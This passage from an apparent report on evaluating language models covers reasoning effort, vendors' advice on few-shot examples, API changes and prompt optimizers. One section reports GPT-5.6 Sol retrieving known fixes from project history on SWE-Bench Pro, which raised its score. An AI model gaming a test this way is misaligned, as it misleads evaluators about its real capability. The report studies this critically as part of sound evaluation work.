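| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

Luna gained 26 points between no reasoning and the highest effort tested, about twice the largest gain that the step-by-step phrase produced on the same benchmark in 2025. The effect was larger on the 2026 AIME, where Terra went from 7.3% to 97.0%. For the three GPT models, most of the improvement on both benchmarks came between no reasoning and low effort. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on both at low effort than with no reasoning, perhaps because it wrote out more of its working in the visible answer when its separate reasoning was off.

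The effort setting hasn't entirely replaced prompt wording, because in some models the setting is a keyword in the prompt. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The keywords work because of that training, whereas "Let's think step by step" worked on text-davinci-002 without any training for that purpose. Alibaba's Qwen3 instead cuts off the reasoning when it reaches a budget, and Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 in training for exceeding one, so "high" effort doesn't mean the same thing for different companies' models.

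More reasoning effort usually raises scores, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shows the model's score on a set of very hard competition problems rising from 25.3% to 65.6%. On a test of word meanings, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* found a gain of 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which already scored 95.0% at low effort, and 7.3 points for the weaker GPT-5 Nano. In *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning may lead a model to consider more details of an image that it has misread.

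Extra effort can also raise a score for the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve fixing or extending existing software. Its score rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. But the project history contained the correct fixes, and Sol looked them up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels. With 44 tasks the estimates are rough, but the original gain may have come entirely from looking up the answers.

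The software that runs a model can affect its score more than the effort level does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, it scored between 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With no reasoning it scored 35.2%, twice its low-effort score. When the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level.

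Higher effort also tends to cost more money. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the most expensive setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. They recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort tested, this raised Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of that improvement comes from giving the model a second attempt, which the fixed setting didn't get. The method also needs a reliable way to detect wrong answers, such as a program's tests, which many everyday questions lack.

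## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend, and on what evidence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all advise developers on how to use examples in prompts, and their advice conflicts. Google's advice also differs between two of its own pages. The companies support most of their advice with illustrations or no evidence, and the only figures relevant to examples come from one set of internal tests at OpenAI.

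### Current advice on examples

*Prompt design strategies*, Google's guide for developers who use Gemini models through its API, recommends always including examples. It says developers can remove the instructions if the examples show the task clearly enough. But Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says to always accompany examples with clear instructions, because a model might otherwise pick up an unintended pattern.

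One of Google's illustrations shows how that could happen. The model is asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. Without examples, it picks the longer one because that one has more detail. When Google adds two examples, about the blue sky and earthquakes, in which the shorter explanation is the right answer, the model switches to the shorter explanation of snow.

In both examples, however, the shorter explanation is a sentence fragment ("Due to Rayleigh scattering effect") and the longer one is a full sentence. The examples therefore fit both a rule to choose the shorter explanation and a rule to choose the fragment. Both explanations of snow are full sentences, so only the length rule gives an answer. If a later question offered a long fragment and a short sentence, the two rules would give different answers. A written instruction to prefer short explanations would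 remove the ambiguity.

Google Cloud's illustration shows a similar side effect. A prompt asks for a phone's specifications as JSON, a structured text format, and the model labels the fields "RAM" and "Storage". When the prompt includes one example with lowercase labels, the model writes "ram" and "storage". It also copies the example in adding a field for the product's name, which its first answer left out.

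In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and says a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. It advises developers to use varied examples that resemble the real task and to wrap them in tags. For models that reason before answering, it also recommends examples that give a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer.

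OpenAI's advice depends on the model. For o-series reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommended trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It warned that examples that don't match the instructions closely may produce poor results. For the GPT-5.6 models, *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to keep examples that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still teaches few-shot prompting for all kinds of models. Its sample prompt has one product review for each of three labels, which avoids the majority-label bias Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

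The providers give less advice about examples for their newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no advice on examples and is mainly about how independently the model should work, how it writes and how much it tests its code. In late November 2026, it covered models up to GPT-6.1 but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The model-specific advice on Google's page in July was for Gemini 3, and Anthropic's main guide in October covered models up to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* is mostly about settings that developers have to change.

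### How the advice has changed

In late 2025, Anthropic told developers to include three to five examples and added, "More examples = better performance, especially for complex tasks." It has since dropped both the number and the claim from its main guide. The claim was too general, since adding examples eventually made several models perform worse in Tang and colleagues' tests.

Anthropic supported the old advice with one before-and-after illustration, in which Claude sorted customer feedback into categories. Without an example, Claude wrote a long explanation and gave each comment only one category, even when its own analysis mentioned several problems. With an example, it left out the explanation and gave some comments two categories.

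The illustration shows that an example can change the format of an answer, but it is poor evidence about accuracy. The second prompt contained one example, not three to five. It also explained why the company wanted the analysis, so the example wasn't the only difference between the prompts. And the example was one of the five comments Claude had to classify, so the prompt already contained one of the answers.

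Anthropic's newer guidance uses examples more narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model is more likely than its predecessor to reproduce passages of a source without marking them as quotations. Anthropic recommends adding one complete example, with a request, a correct response and an explanation of why the response is correct. The explanation shows the model which feature of the example matters, so this follows Google Cloud's advice to combine examples with instructions. It also resembles OpenAI's advice to keep examples that fix a known fault. Anthropic doesn't report how often the fault occurred before and after the example was added.

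Both companies also warn developers against reusing old prompts unchanged. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic says that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result and let the model decide how to reach it. OpenAI says older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help. Its suggested outline for a GPT-5.5 prompt has seven parts, including the goal, the success criteria and when to stop, but it has no part for examples, unlike the outline in OpenAI's general guide.

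The trend toward shorter prompts isn't uniform. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models did. It also offers instructions for developers to paste in, one of which is more than 100 words long. But OpenAI warns that Astra is more sensitive to unclear or conflicting instructions in the files it reads, so removing contradictions may matter more for this model than reducing length.

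### OpenAI's figures for leaner prompts

OpenAI recommends removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions. As evidence, it reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents, while cutting total tokens by 41 to 66% and cost by 33 to 67%.

The savings are plausible because an agent makes many requests and usually processes the same system prompt each time. If an agent makes 40 requests, each with 10,000 tokens of instructions, examples and tool descriptions, cutting this material to 4,000 tokens per request saves 240,000 of the 400,000 tokens.

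The higher scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't give separate results for instructions, examples and tool descriptions, so the examples could have raised the scores, lowered them or had no effect. In a hypothetical case, removing repeated instructions adds 7 points, simplifying the tool descriptions adds 4 and removing the examples subtracts 3. If these effects simply add up, the lean prompt scores 8 points higher than the original, but it would score 11 points higher if it kept the examples.

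To separate the three effects, an evaluator would have to test all eight combinations of keeping or trimming each part. Changing one part at a time, as OpenAI recommends to developers, takes fewer tests but can miss interactions, such as when examples become useful only after the instructions that duplicate them are gone.

OpenAI also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the size of the gain:

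- It doesn't say how many tasks and runs the sample contained, or how it chose them.
- It gives neither the original scores nor the prompts, so a reader can't tell how bloated the originals were.
- It doesn't say whether 10 to 15% means percentage points. If the original score was 60%, a relative gain would bring it to between 66 and 69%, and a gain in points would bring it to between 70 and 75%.
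- It doesn't say whether it trimmed the prompts on the same tasks that it used to measure the improvement. If it did, some of the gain could be luck in choosing the best version.

OpenAI warns that results will vary by workload, and tells developers to treat the ranges as directional and check any changes on tasks from their own applications. The figures are still a good reason to try trimming a long agent prompt. They are weak evidence for trimming a short classification prompt with four examples, which may have no repetition to remove.

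### The advice compared with the evidence

The table sets the main recommendations against the evidence each company offers and the independent studies described earlier.

| Recommendation | Company's evidence | Independent evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include examples (Google) | Illustrations | Guo and colleagues: GPT-5.2 gained in all ten classification comparisons. Cheng and colleagues: almost no gain for strong models in mathematics | Well for classification, poorly as a general rule |
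| Clear examples can replace instructions (Google) | Illustrations | Wei and colleagues: instruction-tuned models resisted examples that contradicted a label's usual meaning | Poorly |
| Accompany examples with instructions (Google Cloud) | A reason, but no test | Pushkin and colleagues: a format instruction made answers much easier to extract, but slightly lowered one model's accuracy | Moderately |
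| Avoid too many examples (Google) | None | Tang and colleagues: four of seven models peaked at roughly 5 to 20, while one kept improving | Moderately; depends on the model |
| Use examples to steer format (Anthropic) | One illustration on an older page | Pushkin and colleagues: with more examples, Qwen2.5 learned to write answers in the form the harness needed | Well |
| Use examples with reasoning models (Anthropic) | None | Wang and colleagues: similar solved problems lowered the scores of five open reasoning models | Doubtful for mathematics |
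| Try reasoning models without examples first (OpenAI) | Customers' comparisons of models | The same results from Wang and colleagues | Well for mathematics, unclear for classification |
| Don't tell reasoning models to think step by step (OpenAI) | None | Meincke and colleagues: changes of about 3 points either way, for 20 to 80% more time | Well |
| Give the model a role (Anthropic) | None | Basil and colleagues: little effect on accuracy. Hu and colleagues: better ratings for some kinds of writing | Moderately for style, poorly for accuracy |
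| Trim long prompts (OpenAI) | Internal coding tests, without details | No direct test in these studies | Suggestive |
| Test several effort levels (Anthropic, OpenAI) | General statements about results | Sun and colleagues: 8 to 26 points between no reasoning and the highest effort tested, for four models on GPQA Diamond | Well |

OpenAI supports its o-series advice mostly with quotations from customers. One company that reviews products for sale online reported 88% accuracy on its hardest images with o1, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, with no other changes to its system. Such a comparison helps in choosing a model, but it can't show whether either model would have done better with examples.

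The evidence against using examples with reasoning models may not apply to the format that Anthropic recommends. Wang and colleagues found that long solutions did harm but notes on the useful techniques helped. Anthropic's format, which states the method briefly, is closer to those notes than to a full solution. Wang and colleagues didn't test Claude, so whether the format helps Claude's reasoning is unknown.

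The advice on roles is also easier to defend than the table may suggest, because Anthropic says only that a role focuses Claude's behavior and tone, not that it makes answers more correct.

Developers who test their prompts properly could arrive at the same prompt from Google's rule or OpenAI's rule for the o-series. Without that testing, developers who follow Google's rule and always include examples may keep some that don't help or that make results worse, while those who follow OpenAI's and start without examples may miss a gain on a task such as detecting sarcasm. The evidence better supports Google's starting point for tasks with unusual categories and OpenAI's for mathematics on a reasoning model.

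### Reliable products and maximum scores

The companies write these guides for developers building products. OpenAI describes prompt engineering as writing instructions so that a model consistently produces what the developer needs. It recommends using one fixed version of a model, because even versions within the same family can respond differently to a prompt. The best prompt may be different for an evaluator who instead wants to know the most a model can do.

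In an invented example, a developer tries two prompts on 1,000 requests. With prompt A, 995 responses are in the required format and 800 contain the right answer. With prompt B, 930 are in the required format and 840 contain the right answer somewhere. If badly formatted responses crash the developer's program, prompt A is better because it causes 5 crashes instead of 70. An evaluator who can extract the answers regardless of format would choose prompt B, because it shows that the model can answer at least 84% of the requests correctly.

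Some advice can help developers without changing the score on a benchmark that counts only successful tasks. For example, Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes or extends code that nobody asked it to change. Anthropic provides an instruction against this and says it substantially reduced the unrequested additions, with no measurable change in how many tasks succeeded.

Other advice could lower a score. OpenAI recommends that GPT-5.6 ask for confirmation before it deletes things, buys things or writes to outside systems. In an automated test with no person to reply, an agent that stops to ask may never finish. Fable 5.1 sometimes asks permission for work the user has already requested, so Anthropic suggests that developers tell it that it is working autonomously and that the user can't answer questions. An evaluator who leaves out an instruction like this could conclude that a model can't do a task when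 it has only stopped to ask permission.

Cost also matters differently for the two aims. A company might accept a slightly lower score to halve its bill, and OpenAI advises developers to compare quality, speed and cost together. In an elicitation test, cost only limits which configurations the evaluator can try. A provider's recommended prompt is therefore worth including in such a test, but there's no reason to assume it is the best one.

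### Interface changes that break older tests

Even a well-chosen test prompt is useless if the provider's API rejects it. Anthropic and OpenAI have removed several controls that evaluators used with earlier models:

| Older method | Obstacle | Models affected include | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's answer | The API returns an error | Claude 4.6 models and later | Format instructions or a fixed output schema |
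| Compare the probabilities of answer options | No token probabilities while the model reasons | GPT-6 family | Score written answers over repeated runs |
| Set the temperature to 0 | The API rejects or ignores the setting | GPT-6 models while reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 | Average over repeated runs |
| Ask for written reasoning in a set format | The model may decline | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5 | Read the provider's summary of the reasoning |
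| Compare reasoning with no reasoning | Developers can't turn reasoning off | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 | Compare effort levels |
| Change an earlier message but keep the model's reasoning | The API returns an error or removes the reasoning | Claude Fable 5.2 | Run the whole conversation again |

**Prefilled answers.** Evaluators could once prefill the start of Claude's reply with text such as "The correct answer is (", so that the next token had to be an option's letter. This made answers easy to extract. Anthropic notes that developers also used prefilling to avoid unnecessary refusals, which could matter in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic now recommends direct instructions or structured outputs, a feature that forces the reply to follow a given schema.

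Kojima and colleagues' second prompt, which extracted the final answer, also depended on continuing the model's text. With a current Claude model, an evaluator can instead quote the earlier reply in a new message and ask for the final answer, but that is a different prompt and may not give the same score.

Like Fable 5.1, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that force it to call a particular tool. Some harnesses make a model submit its answer through such a call. Evaluators now have to ask for the call in the prompt and allow for cases where the model doesn't make it.

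**Token probabilities.** OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities from GPT-6 calls unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so evaluators can't score their multiple-choice answers by comparing the options' probabilities, or apply Zhao and colleagues' correction for label bias. Hua and colleagues' findings suggest that losing probability-based scoring may matter little.

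The loss of temperature is more inconvenient. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Cheng and colleagues relied on this to rule out sampling luck when examples changed individual answers. With random sampling, a model that gets a question right in 90% of runs will give one right and one wrong answer in 18% of pairs of runs, even if the prompt stays the same:

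$$2p(1-p)=2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$$

An evaluator therefore needs repeated runs of each prompt to find out whether the prompt changed anything, which multiplies the cost.

A harness may also record "temperature 0" for a run in which the setting had no effect. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists prompts that the company's safety classifiers may block as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. They include prompts that ask for a scratchpad before the answer, a "reasoning" field in JSON output, or the full reasoning word for word. Many chain-of-thought tests use prompts like these. "Let's think step by step" isn't on the list, but a few-shot prompt whose examples fill in a scratchpad is close to the scratchpad prompts that are. Evaluators can still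 ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind an answer, and they can use a separate setting to get a summary of the reasoning.

These refusals can distort a score without causing an obvious failure. The API returns a refusal as a normal response, with a code that gives the reason and possibly no text. A harness that checks only the text would mark the question wrong, and the evaluator would count a blocked request as a lack of ability.

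Developers can also have another model answer when the first one refuses. Anthropic's servers don't do this for blocked requests about reasoning, but they can do it for other categories, including cybersecurity, where the classifiers sometimes block harmless work. Some answers in a test of Fable could therefore come from Claude Opus 4.8. After a switch, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. The response names the model that answered, so an evaluator can detect a switch by recording that field.

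**Reasoning that is always on.** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists five recent models, three of which always have thinking turned on: Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Evaluators can't repeat Sun and colleagues' comparison between no reasoning and low effort on these models. Telling the model not to think is no substitute, because the instruction doesn't work equally well on all of them. Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests such an instruction didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. The "direct" prompt in Meincke and colleagues' step-by-step experiment would therefore test something different on each model.

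Old limits on output length also cause trouble, because thinking counts toward the maximum number of tokens. Fable 5.2 can reach a low limit before it writes any answer, which could easily happen with Manik and Wang's limit of 256 tokens for multiple-choice questions.

Omitting the effort setting also makes the comparison unequal, because Anthropic's default is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. Setting both to "high" doesn't fully fix this, since Anthropic says the same effort level doesn't represent the same amount of thinking on different models, even on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

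Wang and colleagues deleted an example after the model had reasoned with it. That experiment won't work on Fable 5.2, because Anthropic returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form and its API accepts this reasoning in later requests only if everything before it is unchanged. An evaluator who deletes the example gets an error, or can choose to have the API remove the reasoning, which the experiment needs to keep.

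Anthropic explains in *Preserved thinking* that it introduced the restriction to prevent distillation, the unauthorized use of Claude's outputs to train another model. A user could edit the earlier messages to get Claude to print its encrypted reasoning. On Fable 5.2, the API also discards reasoning from an unrelated account. So a second research group can repeat a test from the beginning, but it can't continue the first group's transcript with the reasoning intact.

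Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own computers can still write the start of its answers, read its token probabilities and edit its reasoning. This makes it easier to study how prompts work in open models than in the leading closed ones, where some of the most informative experiments cannot be repeated exactly.

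## Searching for better prompts automatically, and the effect on leaderboards

Developers usually improve a prompt by editing it by hand and retesting it. A prompt optimizer automates this work. Given some questions with known answers and a scoring rule, it tries many prompts and returns the one that scored best. An optimizer can find a different prompt for each model, so a leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt may rank them differently from one that uses the best prompt found for each model.

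### How three optimizers work

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) describes two optimizers available in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. One of them, bootstrapped few-shot with random search, looks for good examples and leaves the instructions unchanged. The developer supplies a starting prompt, training questions and a scoring rule, and chooses how many examples a prompt should contain and how many sets of examples to try. The optimizer runs the model on the training questions and keeps the attempts that score well enough, including any reasoning the model wrote, as possible examples. It then draws random sets of these examples, measures the model's accuracy with each set (preferably on separate validation questions) and returns the best set.

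The training data needs only questions and final answers, because the model writes the reasoning itself. Pushkin and colleagues similarly used models' own correct solutions as examples. The method has two drawbacks. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which then goes into the prompt, and the hardest questions rarely become examples because the model fails them.

MIPRO also searches for instructions. It makes sets of examples in the same way. A language model then writes several candidate instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program, some successful attempts, and earlier instructions with their scores. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples give 100 combinations, too many to test fully, so MIPRO tries combinations on small random batches of questions and uses a statistical model of the results to decide what to try next. Periodically, it takes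 the combination with the best average so far and tests it on the whole training set, and at the end it returns the combination that did best in these full tests. Later studies mostly use an updated version, MIPROv2.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a note on which requirement an answer missed. It divides the training questions into a feedback set and a comparison set. In each round, it runs an existing prompt on a few feedback questions and shows a language model the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the comments. The model identifies what went wrong and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same few questions, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on the whole comparison set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison set.

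GEPA doesn't always revise the prompt with the highest average. Suppose the pool contains three prompts with these results on four comparison questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Prompt A has the best average, but only B solves question 4, so B may contain something useful that A lacks. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It then picks A or B at random, with odds of 3 to 2, because A has the top score on three questions and B on two.

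Agrawal and colleagues compared the optimizers on six benchmarks, including mathematics and questions that require a search through several documents. The average scores were:

| Model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.2 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The largest gain was on HotpotQA, where GPT-4.1 Mini went from 38.0 to 69.0 with GEPA. One of the starting prompts for that benchmark little more than named the input and output fields. GEPA replaced it with a prompt explaining that the second search should look for documents the first one had missed. A competent developer would probably have written something similar, so the poor starting prompt accounts for much of the gain. Optimization can also lower scores, as it did when MIPROv2 took Qwen3 8B from 27.3% to 20.0% on the 2025 AIME.

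Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini do as badly as possible on the AIME. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model had copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of filling in its answer, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

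### Five prompting methods on HELM

Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) typically gives every model one fixed prompt per benchmark. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects scores. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, the small Qwen3 4B and one reasoning model, o3 Mini. The seven benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and four medical ones: MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes), Medec (errors in clinical texts), HeadQA and MedBullets (both exam questions).

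They began with HELM's own prompt, which has no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. The second method put the same instruction into DSPy's structured template, and the third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The last two used random search and MIPROv2 to add up to three examples, and MIPROv2 also rewrote the instructions. These are the averages over all models and benchmarks, with the text each method added to the prompt:

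| Prompt | Average accuracy | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's own | 60.5% | 0 |
| Structured template | 61.4% | 138 |
| Structured template, step by step | 66.2% | 164 |
| Optimized (mean of the two optimizers) | 66.3% | about 1,800 |

Nearly all of the gain came from asking for reasoning. After that, optimization added 0.1 points and made the prompt about 1,600 tokens longer. o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked, scored 73.2% with the plain template and 72.7% with the step-by-step version. Asking for reasoning also made the rest of the prompt matter less. On MedCalc-Bench, the standard deviation of Qwen3 4B's scores was 3.5 points across three prompts that didn't ask for reasoning and 1.0 across three that did.

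Some results differed from the average. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score to 78.8%, from 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it cut Llama's score from 68.5% to 56.5%. The optimizer had only 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, so each prompt's validation score had a standard error of about 8 points, and the optimizer could easily have picked a bad prompt. Aali and colleagues also tried GEPA on MMLU-Pro, where it beat HELM's prompt for five of the six models but the step-by-step prompt for only two.

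Like examples in classification, optimization may be more useful when the right answer depends on people's judgment. Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o judge whether answers were faithful to a document, using human labels as the standard. On 375 held-out cases, it scored 82.1% with step-by-step reasoning, 84.0% after random search and 85.9% after MIPROv2. MIPROv2's gain over step-by-step reasoning is 14 cases, and it was the best of six optimizers on those same cases, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain.

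Aali and colleagues report that structured prompting improves accuracy by 6% on average. They took the best method for each model and averaged the gains over HELM's prompt, which were 5.0 points for Claude, 4.8 for Gemini, 4.9 for GPT-4o, 2.3 for o3 Mini, 7.0 for Llama and 12.6 for Qwen3 4B. The average is 6.1 points, or 4.8 without Qwen3 4B. They chose the best method using the test scores, which biases the average upward. The effect is small, because giving every model the same step-by-step prompt already produces an average gain of 5.7 points.

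The rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed by 78.4% to 80.6% when each used its best prompt. These leads amount to 8 and 22 questions out of 1,000, and either could be due to the choice of questions. Two other changes are harder to attribute to chance. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini to 6.5 ahead, and on MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude to 0.6 behind.

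All three reversals also appear if every model gets the step-by-step prompt, so they don't depend on tuning a prompt for each model. HELM's prompt gave o3 Mini an advantage because no other model reasoned at length without being prompted to.

Two details of the set-up limit what the study can show. The outputs were under 200 tokens, so the models had room for only brief reasoning. The optimizers may also have seen some of the test questions. Aali and colleagues write that they did not, but the MedBullets test set has 308 questions, exactly as many as the optimizers' training and validation sets combined (246 and 62). For GPQA, the optimizers had 448 questions and the test set has 446. If the questions overlapped, the optimizers had an unfair advantage, yet they averaged no more than 0.3 points above the step-by-step prompt on either benchmark.

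### How picking the best prompt inflates its score

Choosing a prompt by its test score favors prompts that were lucky on those particular questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. GPQA, with 446 questions and scores near 60%, is a convenient case. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{446}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. Suppose five prompts are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the winner appears about 2.7 points better than it is. Claude's GPQA scores with the four structured prompts were 61.4%, 61.9%, 62.1% and 64.1%, a spread that chance could easily produce.

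In practice, the errors aren't independent, because all the prompts face the same questions. If the test happens to contain many easy questions, every prompt scores too high, but this doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only the luck that differs between prompts affects which one wins. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation becomes

$$1.16\times2.3\times\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \text{points}$$

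For two prompts that are each right 60% of the time, $1-\rho$ equals the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, divided by 0.48. If that share is 12%, the correlation is 0.75 and the inflation is half as large, about 1.35 points. The inflation is smaller still if one prompt really is much better, because chance then has less effect on which prompt scores higher.

Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't affect the final score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model's weights never change, because the bias comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt, not from the model memorizing answers.

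A held-out score is less precise because it uses fewer questions. Splitting GPQA in half raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.3 points. The held-out score also tends to underestimate the elicited capability, which is the best score obtainable with any of the prompts, because the evaluator may not have picked the best prompt. The chosen prompt's score on the questions used to select it tends to overestimate that capability, so on average the true maximum lies between the two scores.

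Choosing the right prompt can take more questions than evaluators expect. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored 20 prompts on five random samples of questions, using three small models. Even with 200 questions per sample, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five samples. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, each sample had a different winner. The way answers were extracted from the models' output may have affected some of these results. Prompts selected for Qwen2.5-7B averaged at most 35% on GSM8K, whereas Pushkin and colleagues measured 88.6% with the same model and no examples.

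*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) raised a related problem with early few-shot results. Researchers had often used large sets of labeled questions to choose their prompts, but presented the results as what a model could do with a handful of examples. Prompts chosen using only those few examples did barely better than prompts chosen at random.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take a fixed shortlist of tuned prompts and a separate pool of questions. They use part of the pool to weight the prompts and the rest to score them, then repeat this with other splits so that the result depends less on any one split. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, the repeated splits sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning beat the default prompt.

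However, their weights hardly favor the best prompt. In the main experiments, each weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a score between 0 and 1. Prompts scoring 0.70 and 0.60 get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the method reports roughly the shortlist's average score. This may be lower than the best prompt's score because it includes weaker prompts, as well as because it removes the luck involved in picking a winner. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule's result may differ from the performance of the prompt an optimizer would return.

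The same bias affects the top of a leaderboard, where luck helps decide which model comes first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 173 models and the programs around them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of tasks, ranked all the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. Within each sample, every model was scored on the same tasks, as in the real test. After scaling for the size of the real test, they estimated that the top two models' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

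For comparison, if 13 equally good models had independent errors, the top score would be inflated by about 3 points, so testing models on the same tasks probably reduces the inflation a great deal. Even 0.9 points is large relative to progress on the leaderboard, since seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller. Xu and colleagues place 13 models in a leading group that can't be reliably ordered from the test results. They also checked their correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the questions and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

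If each entry is also the best of several prompts, the top score benefits from selection twice.

### Newer models and chess puzzles

Aali and colleagues' newest model dates from August 2025. In October 2026, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six optimizers, including the three described above, on eight models. The optimizers worked with 559 chess puzzles, and the researchers measured the results on another 559, with three runs each. The table shows seven of the models, with the average length of an answer under the starting prompt:

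| Model | Tokens per answer | Starting prompt | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | no gain |

(The eighth, Jev 1.13, picks a move from a list without writing any text, and rose from 7.3% to 9.3%.)

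The two models that produced long outputs, Luna and Muse Spark, had no significant gain. This fits the HELM results, in which optimization added almost nothing once the models reasoned. But Claude Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, which gave short answers, had no significant gain either. For Luna, two optimizers kept the original prompt and the other four lowered the average score. Adding examples without a search lowered it the most, from 31.7% to 23.2%.

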